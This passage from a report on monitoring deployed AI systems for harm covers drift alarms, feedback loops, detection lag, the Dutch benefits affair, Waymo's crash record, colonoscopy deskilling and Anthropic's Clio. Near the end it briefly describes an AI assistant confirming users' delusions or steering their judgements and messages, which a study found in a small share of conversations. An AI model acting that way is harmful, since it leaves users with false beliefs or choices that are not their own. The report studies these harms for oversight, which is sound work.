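In the ten invented weeks, the money falls to £0.09 by week 5 and climbs to £8.85 by week 10. There is no alarm yet, although another week with five errors would take it to £38. The stronger guarantee makes detection somewhat slower, and the delay grows with the length of the quiet period. After a typical year at the normal rate, the city would have so little money left that a doubling of that rate would take about 45 weeks to detect.

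A common solution is to start a new £1 bet every week and add up the money from all of them. If the city raises an alarm only when the total reaches £200, it will go at least 200 weeks on average before a false alarm, but it loses the guarantee about the chance of ever raising one. The closely related cumulative sum chart shows the original bet on a logarithmic scale, with the money topped back up to £1 whenever it falls below that.

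*CURA* (2026) compares the two approaches on AI agents that operate computers. Replacing a cumulative sum with an always-valid test kept false alarms to 9.7% of successful runs, just within the 10% limit. The always-valid test gave earlier warnings but caught fewer failures.

This guarantee is easy to claim by mistake. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) replaced results from an earlier version that had used a separate interval for each sliding window of data. Each interval was valid by itself, but the chance of at least one false alarm over a long run exceeded the stated limit.

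### Separating the level from the link

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) studies models that predict which homeowners will repay their mortgages early. It uses always-valid tests to distinguish a change in how many homeowners repay early from a change in which kinds of homeowners do. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so a model may predict too few repayments even though it still ranks borrowers well.

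Xu therefore takes the month's number of early repayments as given and examines which loans were repaid early. Suppose 300 of 20,000 loans end early instead of the expected 150. If these are still mostly loans with high scores, the bank only needs to correct the overall level of its predictions. If they are spread more evenly across the scores, the link between score and early repayment has weakened.

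Xu used loans from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company, to simulate months with a fixed link but the real mix of loans and number of repayments. For a model retrained every year, the simulation reproduced 78% of the monthly variation in AUC between 2004 and 2015, and 70% in later data. The 95% intervals are wide (57% to 100% and 48% to 100%), but a bank that investigated every dip in AUC would probably spend most of its time on dips caused by chance and changes in its loan book.

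The tests also found changes worth investigating. For a model left unchanged since 2015, the test of the overall level raised an alarm in January 2018, and a test of the link detected a weakening in April 2018. The method assumes that borrowers act independently once the month's conditions are taken into account. This assumption may fail if, for example, a lender contacts many similar customers at once.

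### Do drift alarms predict worse performance?

Dolin and colleagues want formal tests to become standard for clinical AI. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch. They propose separate tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance, τ, set in advance:

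performance before launch − performance now > τ

The tolerance matters because, with millions of patients, even a trivial change will be statistically significant. Dolin and colleagues also recommend looking for groups in which performance has fallen while the average has not. They prefer testing to letting a model update itself continuously. Continuous updating needs a steady supply of correct outcomes and leaves regulators without a fixed version to examine.

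Their own performance test also needs true outcomes, which may arrive months later. The basic version compares one sample from before launch with one from after, so a hospital that ran it every week would face the repeated-testing problem again unless it added a sequential method. They argue for formal testing but do not trial it, and they leave out generative AI. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, apply similar reasoning more broadly, to limits on unfairness and unsafe behaviour, and note that safety is much harder to specify than fairness.

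Field evidence suggests that some warning signs are much more useful than others. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. It tracked AUC and the *calibration slope*, which is 1 when differences in predicted risk match real differences and falls below 1 when the predictions are too extreme.

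| System | AUC: before launch, first 6 months, later | Slope: before launch, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration had clearly worsened while AUC had barely changed. This matters wherever staff act on a fixed threshold, because a model can rank patients correctly and still send the wrong number of them over it. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* gives an extreme example. Over six simulated years, a model's AUC rose slightly from 0.860 to 0.875, while its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. (The earlier figures come from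 the data used to train the model, which flatters them.)

Kopanitsa found that missing inputs, late data and changes in which inputs were available tracked the loss of calibration, but changes in patients' demographics hardly did. These signals could give early warning, because a hospital can see immediately that a laboratory value is missing but may wait weeks for the outcome. However, the study measured associations over time, not the share of alarms that proved right, and another change in the hospital could have caused both the data problems and the loss of calibration.

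*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing alarms. The study simulated the deployment of a model that predicted deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, and looked for shifts without using the outcomes. An upgrade of the troponin test, used to diagnose heart attacks, raised no alarm. Changes in how often one hospital ordered two other blood tests did raise alarms, and the model's AUC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease. Since the researchers chose which events to examine, the results don't show how often an alarm in ordinary use would be false.

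Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, studied hospital records from 2008 to 2019 and also found that shifts in the data matched changes in performance. The main shift was a switch to a new system of diagnosis codes, so the match is evidence from one large event, not from 12 independent years. Together, these studies justify checking performance when a drift alarm goes off, but not treating the alarm as proof that performance has fallen.

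### The trap of success

A system can also appear to fail because people act on its predictions and prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose a hospital's model correctly identifies 100 patients who each have a 50% risk of sepsis. Without treatment, about 50 would become ill. Staff treat all 100 early and prevent 40 of the cases, so only about 10 of the 100 warnings are recorded as correct. Monitoring that compared predictions with outcomes would show a serious deterioration in the model, and this apparent deterioration would grow as treatment prevented more cases.

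Retraining on these records could turn the apparent failure into a real one. The new model would learn that such patients have a 10% risk and might stop warning about them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also describes the opposite case. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, staff give the patient lower priority for treatment, and the patient dies. Retraining on that death reinforces the mistake.

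One remedy is to monitor only untreated patients, since treatment has not changed their outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that a simple error rate for these patients is misleading, because most of them had low predicted risk. The hospital should instead check whether outcomes change over time among untreated patients with the same predicted risk.

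This works if the recorded information accounts for the decision to treat, or if any hidden difference between treated and untreated patients stays constant. It would fail if doctors gradually became better at spotting the sick patients whom the model underrates, because the untreated group would then be healthier than before. It also becomes slow when staff trust the model so much that they leave hardly any high-risk patients untreated.

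Feng and colleagues tested their version of the cumulative sum chart on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The chart raised an alarm for the unchanged model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained model stayed well calibrated. They advise using separate data for retraining and monitoring, because otherwise the new model is judged on the same outcomes it was trained on.

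Assigning decisions at random gives a cleaner comparison where it is safe. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts hospital readmission, where staff could randomly assign patients to an early follow-up appointment or ordinary discharge. But withholding antibiotics at random from patients with suspected sepsis would be indefensible. The city's benefits tool has a milder version of the problem, because investigators find errors mainly in applications that the tool flags. Random checks of the applications it passes already provide the missing data.

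Developers can also train the model to predict what would happen without the intervention, as *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) recommends, so that a successful treatment doesn't count as a wrong prediction. Nobody observes this outcome for treated patients, so developers still need data from untreated patients and assumptions that let them apply it to treated ones.

A model can also look more accurate than it is because its predictions influence what staff do. Feng and colleagues point out that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because the model once rated that patient as high risk. Deployers should therefore record whether staff saw each prediction and what they did about it. They can also compare results with a control group. If fewer sepsis warnings come true and sepsis also becomes rarer than in the control group, the system is probably working.

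### What to do after an alarm

Staff should first decide whether people need protection during the search for the cause. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests judging severity by how many people a problem affects, how long it lasts and how much clinical harm it does. If the extra errors are stopping rent money, the city should go back to screening by caseworkers that day, but it can keep the tool running while it investigates if they are delaying a routine letter.

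Staff should next check whether the numbers are right. A new complaints form, a missing data feed or a rise in applications can trigger an alarm even when the model has not changed. Staff should then read some of the cases and work out which part of the system has changed.

| What changed | Typical evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed or recording | Missing or late inputs, new codes | Repair the feed and rescore affected cases |
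| Base rate | More or fewer events, but the ranking holds | Correct the predicted level or move the threshold |
| Link | Different outcomes at the same score, weaker ranking | Review the inputs, then retrain and test |
| Use | More overrides, new types of case, heavier workload | Change the training, staffing or permitted uses |

Kolla and colleagues similarly suggest recalibrating (adjusting the scores without altering the model) after small, frequent shifts and retraining after large, lasting ones. Their own case shows that the right response also depends on the cause of the shift. Recalibrating the veterans' risk scores would keep patients in the same order, so a percentile cut-off would still flag the same tenth of them. Flagging fewer people when fewer are at risk would reduce false positives directly.

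Automatic retraining after every alarm is risky. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examined 29 combinations of models, detection methods and data. In 14 of them, the number of correct alarms was significantly related to the model's error, and in 12 of those 14, more correct alarms went with higher error. This may be because a model that starts again after each alarm has too little new data to learn from.

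Subasri and colleagues report that retraining a model when an alarm sounded raised its AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with an unchanged model. Since AUC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, which is at best slightly better than guessing. This is a reason not to expect a similar gain elsewhere.

A retrained model should therefore run silently beside the old one, on the same cases, before replacing it. Once the city has fixed the problem, it can reset the chart to zero. If the fix was a new model, the city also needs a new estimate of the normal error rate, because the old allowance and alarm level were set for the previous model.

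## The delay between a harm and its detection

A cumulative sum chart can detect a doubling of harmful errors in about five weeks, but only if staff learn of each error in the week it happens. If the city's benefits tool wrongly holds a payment in January and a tribunal overturns the decision in October, the error does not reach the chart until October. By then the tool may have made the same mistake hundreds of times.

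The *detection lag* is the time from the first harm until someone who can act recognises it. The harm continues until that person acts, so an organisation should also track the response time.

### Where the time goes

| Step | What lengthens it | Who can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the harm until it is noticeable | The effect takes months to appear, or people can't tell that a system affected them | The deployer, by explaining decisions and watching early indicators |
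| Until someone records it | No form has a box for it, or the outcome sits in another office's database | Front-line staff and whoever designs their forms |
| Until someone reports it | People don't know where to complain or expect no answer, so many harms go unreported | The deployer, advice charities, and the developer through its contract |
| Until someone recognises a pattern | Staff settle each case separately, or data on applicants' groups arrives late | Analysts, regulators, journalists, and the developer, which can compare its customers |
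| Until someone acts | Nobody has the authority to stop the system, or admitting the fault is expensive | A named manager or, failing that, the courts or parliament |

An organisation can measure its own lag by writing down these dates for every confirmed harm and comparing the median length of each step. Recent figures will look too good because the harms that take longest to surface have not been found yet. A month after launch, for example, the city can only have found harms that took less than a month to detect. It is safer to judge the lag from harms that began at least a year ago.

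### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance on their childcare costs and checked later whether they were entitled to it. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share, officials reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros, instead of the part in dispute. The authority wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters, and tens of thousands of families suffered. Its use of a model to score applications for risk was only one part of the affair.

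| Date | Stage | Law and officials | Risk-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2005 | Harm begins | A new benefits law takes effect. Officials come to read it as "all or nothing", and the courts accept this | Not yet in use |
| 2013 | Harm grows | After news of benefit fraud by a Bulgarian gang, the authority sets up a special anti-fraud team | The authority begins to score applications, and officials check those with the highest scores |
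| 2014 | Noticeable, recorded and reported | The team stops payments to about 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. Parents object | Plays no part in choosing these families, whom officials targeted because they suspected the agency |
| 2016 to 2018 | Harm continues | | Inputs include whether the applicant is a Dutch citizen |
| March 2017 | Pattern recognised internally | A legal adviser at the authority concludes that it acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate parents. Managers do not follow the advice | |
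| August 2017 | Pattern recognised publicly | The National Ombudsman criticises the authority and recommends compensation | |
| October 2019 | Acted on | The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, abandons the all-or-nothing reading | |
| July 2020 | Pattern recognised | | The data protection authority finds the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory |
| January 2021 | Acted on | The government resigns after a parliamentary inquiry | |

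The Eindhoven parents noticed the harm as soon as their payments stopped, and their objections created a record of it. Most of the delay came later. More than two and a half years passed between the legal adviser's memo and the court's change of position. Better statistics would not have shortened that period, because managers already had the analysis they needed.

The flaw in the model itself took a long time to detect for a different reason. Parents could not complain about an input that nobody had told them about. Even the officials who checked high-scoring applications did not know why the scores were high, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). An equity audit could have found the problem years earlier.

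The model influenced whom officials checked, while the law and its interpretation determined how much money a family lost if it failed a check. The Eindhoven families would still have lost their benefits if the model had been fair. A milder rule would have greatly reduced what a family lost over a paperwork error, but the model would still have discriminated. Nobody has established how many families were harmed because of the score. It would therefore be wrong to blame the model for the whole affair, or to dismiss its role because officials made the final decisions.

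### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a system makes 5,000 decisions a week and gets an extra 1% of them wrong. It harms 50 people a week, or 1,300 in six months. An organisation could reduce that number by starting with a smaller rollout or detecting the problem sooner.

At first sight the two are interchangeable. A rollout to a tenth of cases would harm 130 people in six months, and so would a full rollout if someone stopped it after two and a half weeks. But a smaller rollout also produces fewer reports, so the pattern takes longer to recognise. A simple model allows for this:

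people harmed = w × L + k ÷ r

Here w is the number of people harmed each week, L is the number of weeks before a harm can lead to a report, r is the share of harmed people who report, and k is the number of reports staff need to recognise a pattern. The table assumes that k is 20 and that staff stop the system as soon as they recognise the pattern.

| Arrangement | People harmed | Weeks until detection |
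|---|---|---|
| Full rollout, 12-week delay, 10% report | 800 | 16 |
| One-tenth rollout, otherwise the same | 260 | 52 |
| Full rollout, 4-week delay, 10% report | 400 | 8 |
| Full rollout, 4-week delay, 50% report | 240 | 5 |
| One-tenth rollout, 4-week delay, 50% report | 60 | 12 |

The smaller rollout reduces the number of people harmed during the initial delay from 600 to 60. The system still harms 200 people before 20 of them complain, but over a longer period.

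Detecting a harm within five weeks at full scale exposes slightly fewer applicants to it than detecting it after a year in a rollout to one-tenth of them. Full deployment also lets all applicants benefit if the system is good. But faster detection requires the organisation to know roughly what to look for. A small rollout limits even harms that nobody has imagined, which is a strong reason to begin with one even when the monitoring is good.

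### When no harm has happened yet

A system with no recorded harms may be safe, or it may not have had enough use for a rare harm to occur. Suppose each use has a probability p of causing a serious harm. The chance of n harmless uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with such a record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 uses without a harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3 in 1,000. If the system then handled a million cases at that rate, it would harm 3,000 people. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the organisation needs 30,000 harmless uses. With one harm in n uses, the limit is about 4.7 ÷ n, and with two it is about 6.3 ÷ n.

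The rule assumes that the uses are independent and resemble future ones, and that the system stays the same. Most importantly, n can include only uses whose outcome someone has checked after enough time for the harm to appear. For example, ten thousand benefit decisions made last week provide almost no evidence about evictions, because evictions take longer to happen.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

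In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

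That was the most favourable case. If the cars did cause deaths, but 20% fewer than human drivers, a study would need 11 billion miles of driving, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could prove the cars safe by test-driving them before launch. They recommended other kinds of test, pilot studies, and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

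A researcher writing in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that the calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Developers also have evidence from design and testing, so it is more useful to ask how much the driving adds to that evidence. This approach is more realistic, but the difficulty remains, because confidence after safe driving then depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

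### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since come close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's most favourable case. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes on similar roads in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
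|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

In the last row, Waymo had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The human injury rate is corrected for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

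These are the company's own comparisons, although it publishes the data behind them. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

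The institute could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Cruise, a rival that has since closed, was involved in 50 police-reportable crashes, but the institute had no mileage to divide them by. The institute's president concluded that the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### What the critics dispute

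*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) includes objections from several researchers. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Empty miles can't explain the whole gap between Waymo and human drivers, since airbags deploy in empty cars too and Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan noted that Waymo has driven mostly on slower urban streets. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways for this reason, so its results don't cover them.

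Death rates are harder to compare. By September 2025 Waymo had driven 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, though it was not directly responsible for either. One of Zipper's experts divided the miles by the deaths and got a worse figure than the average American driver's 80 million miles per death. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, whose writer disclosed that her wife works at Google, replied that this compares two different quantities. Most fatal crashes involve several vehicles, so human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, slightly more often than Waymo was.

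The newer figures narrow the range of possible fatal crash rates, but Waymo could still be much safer than human drivers in this respect or somewhat worse. Any deaths in Waymo's comparison occurred in its three most serious crashes. Even if all three were fatal, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.2 to 3.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The human rate is about 1.8 by The Argument's calculation.

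Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Koopman has estimated that about 2 billion miles would be enough. His earlier post, *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, written when Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, estimated that it would take perhaps 20 years without a death. Waymo now adds about 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, it would reach 2 billion in eight or nine years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

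The number of deaths attributed to an AI system depends on the counting rules. A man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car struck him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). His death would be included in a count of every fatal crash with a Waymo present, but probably not in a count of deaths that Waymo caused.

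Koopman also suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after every major software update, because the earlier miles were driven by old software. This would make it impossible to prove safety from deaths alone. With an update every quarter, or about every 50 million miles, a record with no deaths would still give an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the rate that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough to be useful even after a reset. Over the same 50 million miles, human drivers would have about 190 of them and Waymo about 34 at its present rate, so a serious deterioration would show within weeks.

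An average can also hide a specific danger. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars were driving past stopped school buses. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Both faults can exist alongside a low overall crash rate, and somebody had to examine the individual incidents to find them. Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis incident by incident, whatever the net statistics eventually show.

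### A harm that normal monitoring cannot detect

Some harms develop while every measured result looks good. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. If doctors come to rely on the marks, they may become worse at finding adenomas without the AI. A hospital that measures only examinations done with AI would not detect this decline.

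Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, could look for deskilling because the centres they studied, unusually, still did some examinations without AI after introducing it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, and examinations were then randomly assigned to be done with or without it, according to Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

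Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the fall appeared at several centres and among most of the doctors.

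But the comparison over time was not randomised, so something other than AI may have changed. The centres did far more examinations in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), and tired or hurried doctors find less. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, which is also below the original 28.4%. That could be chance, but we would expect it if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time.

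Three months is also too short to distinguish a lost skill from a lapse of attention that would pass once doctors got used to working without AI again. The study is a good reason to look for the effect elsewhere, but weak evidence of its size. A stronger study would follow centres with and without AI over the same period for a year or more. More simply, a hospital can keep a random share of examinations free of AI and track their detection rate separately.

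Doctors' own skill matters most when the AI is unavailable or systematically wrong. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre put the opposing view as "who cares if more cancer is identified" with AI overall. That would be a fair answer if neither ever happened.

### Early indicators

An adenoma takes years to become a cancer, so a hospital that waited for cancer statistics would learn about a loss of skill too late. The adenoma detection rate is available immediately and predicts the later outcome. In a large American study by Corley and colleagues (2014), each extra percentage point in a doctor's rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer after the colonoscopy. If that relationship held in Poland, a 6-point fall in the rate would mean about 20% more such cancers.

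A measure used in this way is a *surrogate*. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several surrogates. An analyst uses historical records to learn how short-term results predict the long-term outcome, then predicts that outcome for people with and without the new system. The difference is the estimated long-term effect. In a Californian job-training trial, the method could have estimated the effect on employment over nine years from the first year and a half of data.

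Suppose the city wants to know whether its benefits tool leads to evictions, which can take up to two years. In past records, 20% of applicants who were behind with the rent at three months went on to lose their homes, compared with 2% of the others. If the tool raises the share who are behind at three months from 10% to 15%, the predicted eviction rate rises from 3.8% to 4.7%. After three months, the city can therefore estimate that the tool will lead to nine extra evictions per 1,000 applicants.

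The estimate is right only if the tool affects evictions solely through arrears and arrears still predict evictions as they used to. The first condition would fail if the tool's letters frightened people out of claiming other help, and the second if landlords had become more patient.

In a notorious case in medicine, a surrogate measure misled doctors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (1991) compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose heartbeats had responded to treatment. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but killed patients in another way, and 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

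The adenoma detection rate could also mislead, though less seriously. Higher rates were linked to fewer cancers because they came from doctors who searched more thoroughly for everything. If AI mainly finds additional tiny growths that would never have become dangerous, the rate will rise without preventing many cancers.

The Argument's case for Waymo also relies on a surrogate, since it infers fewer deaths from fewer injuries. Liu suggests this inference could fail if robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts, which would make each crash deadlier. This is unlikely to erase Waymo's advantage, because with 95% fewer serious crashes, each one would have to be about 20 times as likely to kill as a serious crash involving a human driver. A surrogate deserves much more trust when the effect on it is this large than when a small change in its relationship to the real outcome would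 reverse the conclusion.

### Asking instead of waiting

An organisation can contact a sample of people itself instead of waiting for harms to be recorded and reported. If a harm that should never happen affects 1% of decisions, checking 300 random decisions gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The sample size comes from using the 3 ÷ n rule in reverse, since 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300.

More often, some decisions were already wrong before the new system was introduced. Suppose the error rate was 2% and the new system raises it to 3%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise, staff need to check about 1,700 decisions, which takes six weeks at 300 a week. If they check decisions made a month earlier, so that the consequences have had time to appear, the total delay is about ten weeks. If the extra errors harm 50 people a week, 500 people will have been harmed by then, compared with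 1,300 after six months.

The calls take perhaps 50 hours of staff time a week at ten minutes each, and the people who don't answer may be the worst affected. Low response weakened the evidence on patients' health in Penda's rollout study. Following up persistently with a small sample is better than sending everyone a survey and hearing from a tenth of them.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release adds users only after no serious harm has appeared in the previous group. When Waymo enters a new city or introduces a new vehicle, it first drives with a specialist on board, then carries employees without one, then people from an interest list, and finally anyone with the app. In Houston the interest-list stage lasted from February to August 2026 and included more than 100,000 riders.

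The 3 ÷ n rule helps to set the size of each stage. After 1,000 uses without harm, expansion is justified only if a harm rate of 3 in 1,000 would be acceptable at the next stage. The length of a stage matters as much as its size, because a stage cannot reveal harms that surface only after it ends. A city that expanded from 1,000 applicants to 10,000 after two weeks would do so before the first appeals arrived. Early users may also be unusually careful or easy to serve, and employees may tolerate faults that would strand a disabled passenger.

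Staging is one answer to a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and institutions depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Kalra and Paddock's proposal to write scheduled reviews into regulation follows the same reasoning.

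Some harms, however, appear only at full scale, so a small stage cannot reveal them. Zipper fears that robotaxis might make travel so pleasant that people drive much more. At Waymo's published rates, one mile by a human driver carries about the same risk of an injury crash as 5.6 miles by Waymo, so robotaxis that replace car trips could drive several times as many miles before injury crashes rose. There is no such margin when a robotaxi trip replaces a train journey, and a trial with a few hundred cars would not show how many people leave the train. For such harms, a regulator can track totals, such as deaths per resident, and keep the power to limit the fleet.

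Staying able to reverse a decision to use AI also takes work. METR's programmers were reluctant to work without AI even for half of their tasks, and the Polish doctors may have become worse at working without it within months. A city that has lost its experienced caseworkers can't bring them back the day it detects a harm. Keeping a small share of cases on the old process preserves the staff's skills as well as the comparison group.

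## Finding harms in conversations with AI assistants

The city's benefits tool does one job, and an investigator or tribunal eventually shows whether it did that job badly. Most of the thousands of jobs that a general AI assistant does have no such check. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found people using Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to debug code, interpret dreams, run fantasy role-playing games and model traffic flow.

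Many requests also have no single right answer. Suppose a woman describes a quarrel and asks whether to leave her husband. Two sensible counsellors might disagree, and the quality of the advice depends on facts about the marriage that she may have left out. The developer has the whole conversation but will probably never learn whether she left or was later glad she did.

Developers can't have people read every conversation with an AI assistant, because there are too many and users confide private things, so they have to rely on software to find the harmful ones.

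### From conversations to patterns

Anthropic built Clio so that its staff could see what people use Claude for without anyone reading the conversations. Suppose a user writes, "My landlord, Mr Novak, wants us out of the flat by Friday. Can he do that?" Clio processes the conversation in six steps.

1. *Extraction.* A language model summarises the conversation and leaves out private details. The result might be "asks whether a landlord can evict a tenant at short notice".
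2. *Grouping.* Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts summaries with similar numbers in the same group.
3. *Removal of small groups.* Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, because a description of three people could identify them.
4. *Summarising.* A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and description, such as "Get advice on eviction and tenants' rights".
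5. *Privacy check.* A model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.
6. *Human review.* Analysts browse the groups on a map or in a hierarchy, and decide which ones need a closer look.

Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This result is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by subject, but it does not show that Clio can recognise harmful ones.

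Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final descriptions of 5,000 real conversations, though they say formal privacy guarantees are difficult to apply to free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one that Clio would remove.

Anthropic turns off some of these protections when it looks for misuse. Safety staff also see small groups, and a few authorised people can trace results back to accounts and read flagged conversations. In one case, Clio revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together the accounts were running a spam operation, and Anthropic banned them.

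Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's other safety software, which had wrongly flagged job applicants' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had missed many translations of sexually explicit text. The team found these mistakes by comparing the software's flags with a second model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. This comparison would not have revealed errors that both made.

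Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Clio also sorts conversations by what people ask for, so bad advice on a harmless subject looks harmless. If Claude wrongly told thousands of tenants that they had to move out by Friday, analysts would see a large group of requests for help with housing.

### Comparing expressed values with stated ones

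Evaluators can also use logs to study what the assistant says. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used a privacy-preserving method to identify the values that Claude 3 and 3.5 models expressed in real conversations, and built a hierarchy from them.

A developer can use such a hierarchy to compare the values its assistant expresses with the values the developer says it stands for. Anthropic, for example, has trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless. If flattery or domination often appeared in their ordinary conversations, that would be evidence against the claim that they have these qualities.

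A good match is weaker evidence, because an assistant can praise honesty and still give a false answer. A value may also be missing only because few users raised a subject that called for it. Expressed values are outputs, and their effect on users remains unknown.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to get closer to measuring effects on users. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely show any of this, so they mainly measured the *potential* for it. An assistant that confirms a user's delusion creates a potential for false beliefs. Users who let it decide who is right in a quarrel could end up with value judgements that are not their own, and those who send its messages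 to a partner word for word could act against their values.

The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A larger model then rated the potential for each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and rated risk factors such as the user's vulnerability on the same scale. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user's regret at sending a message Claude drafted.

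| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% | 720 |
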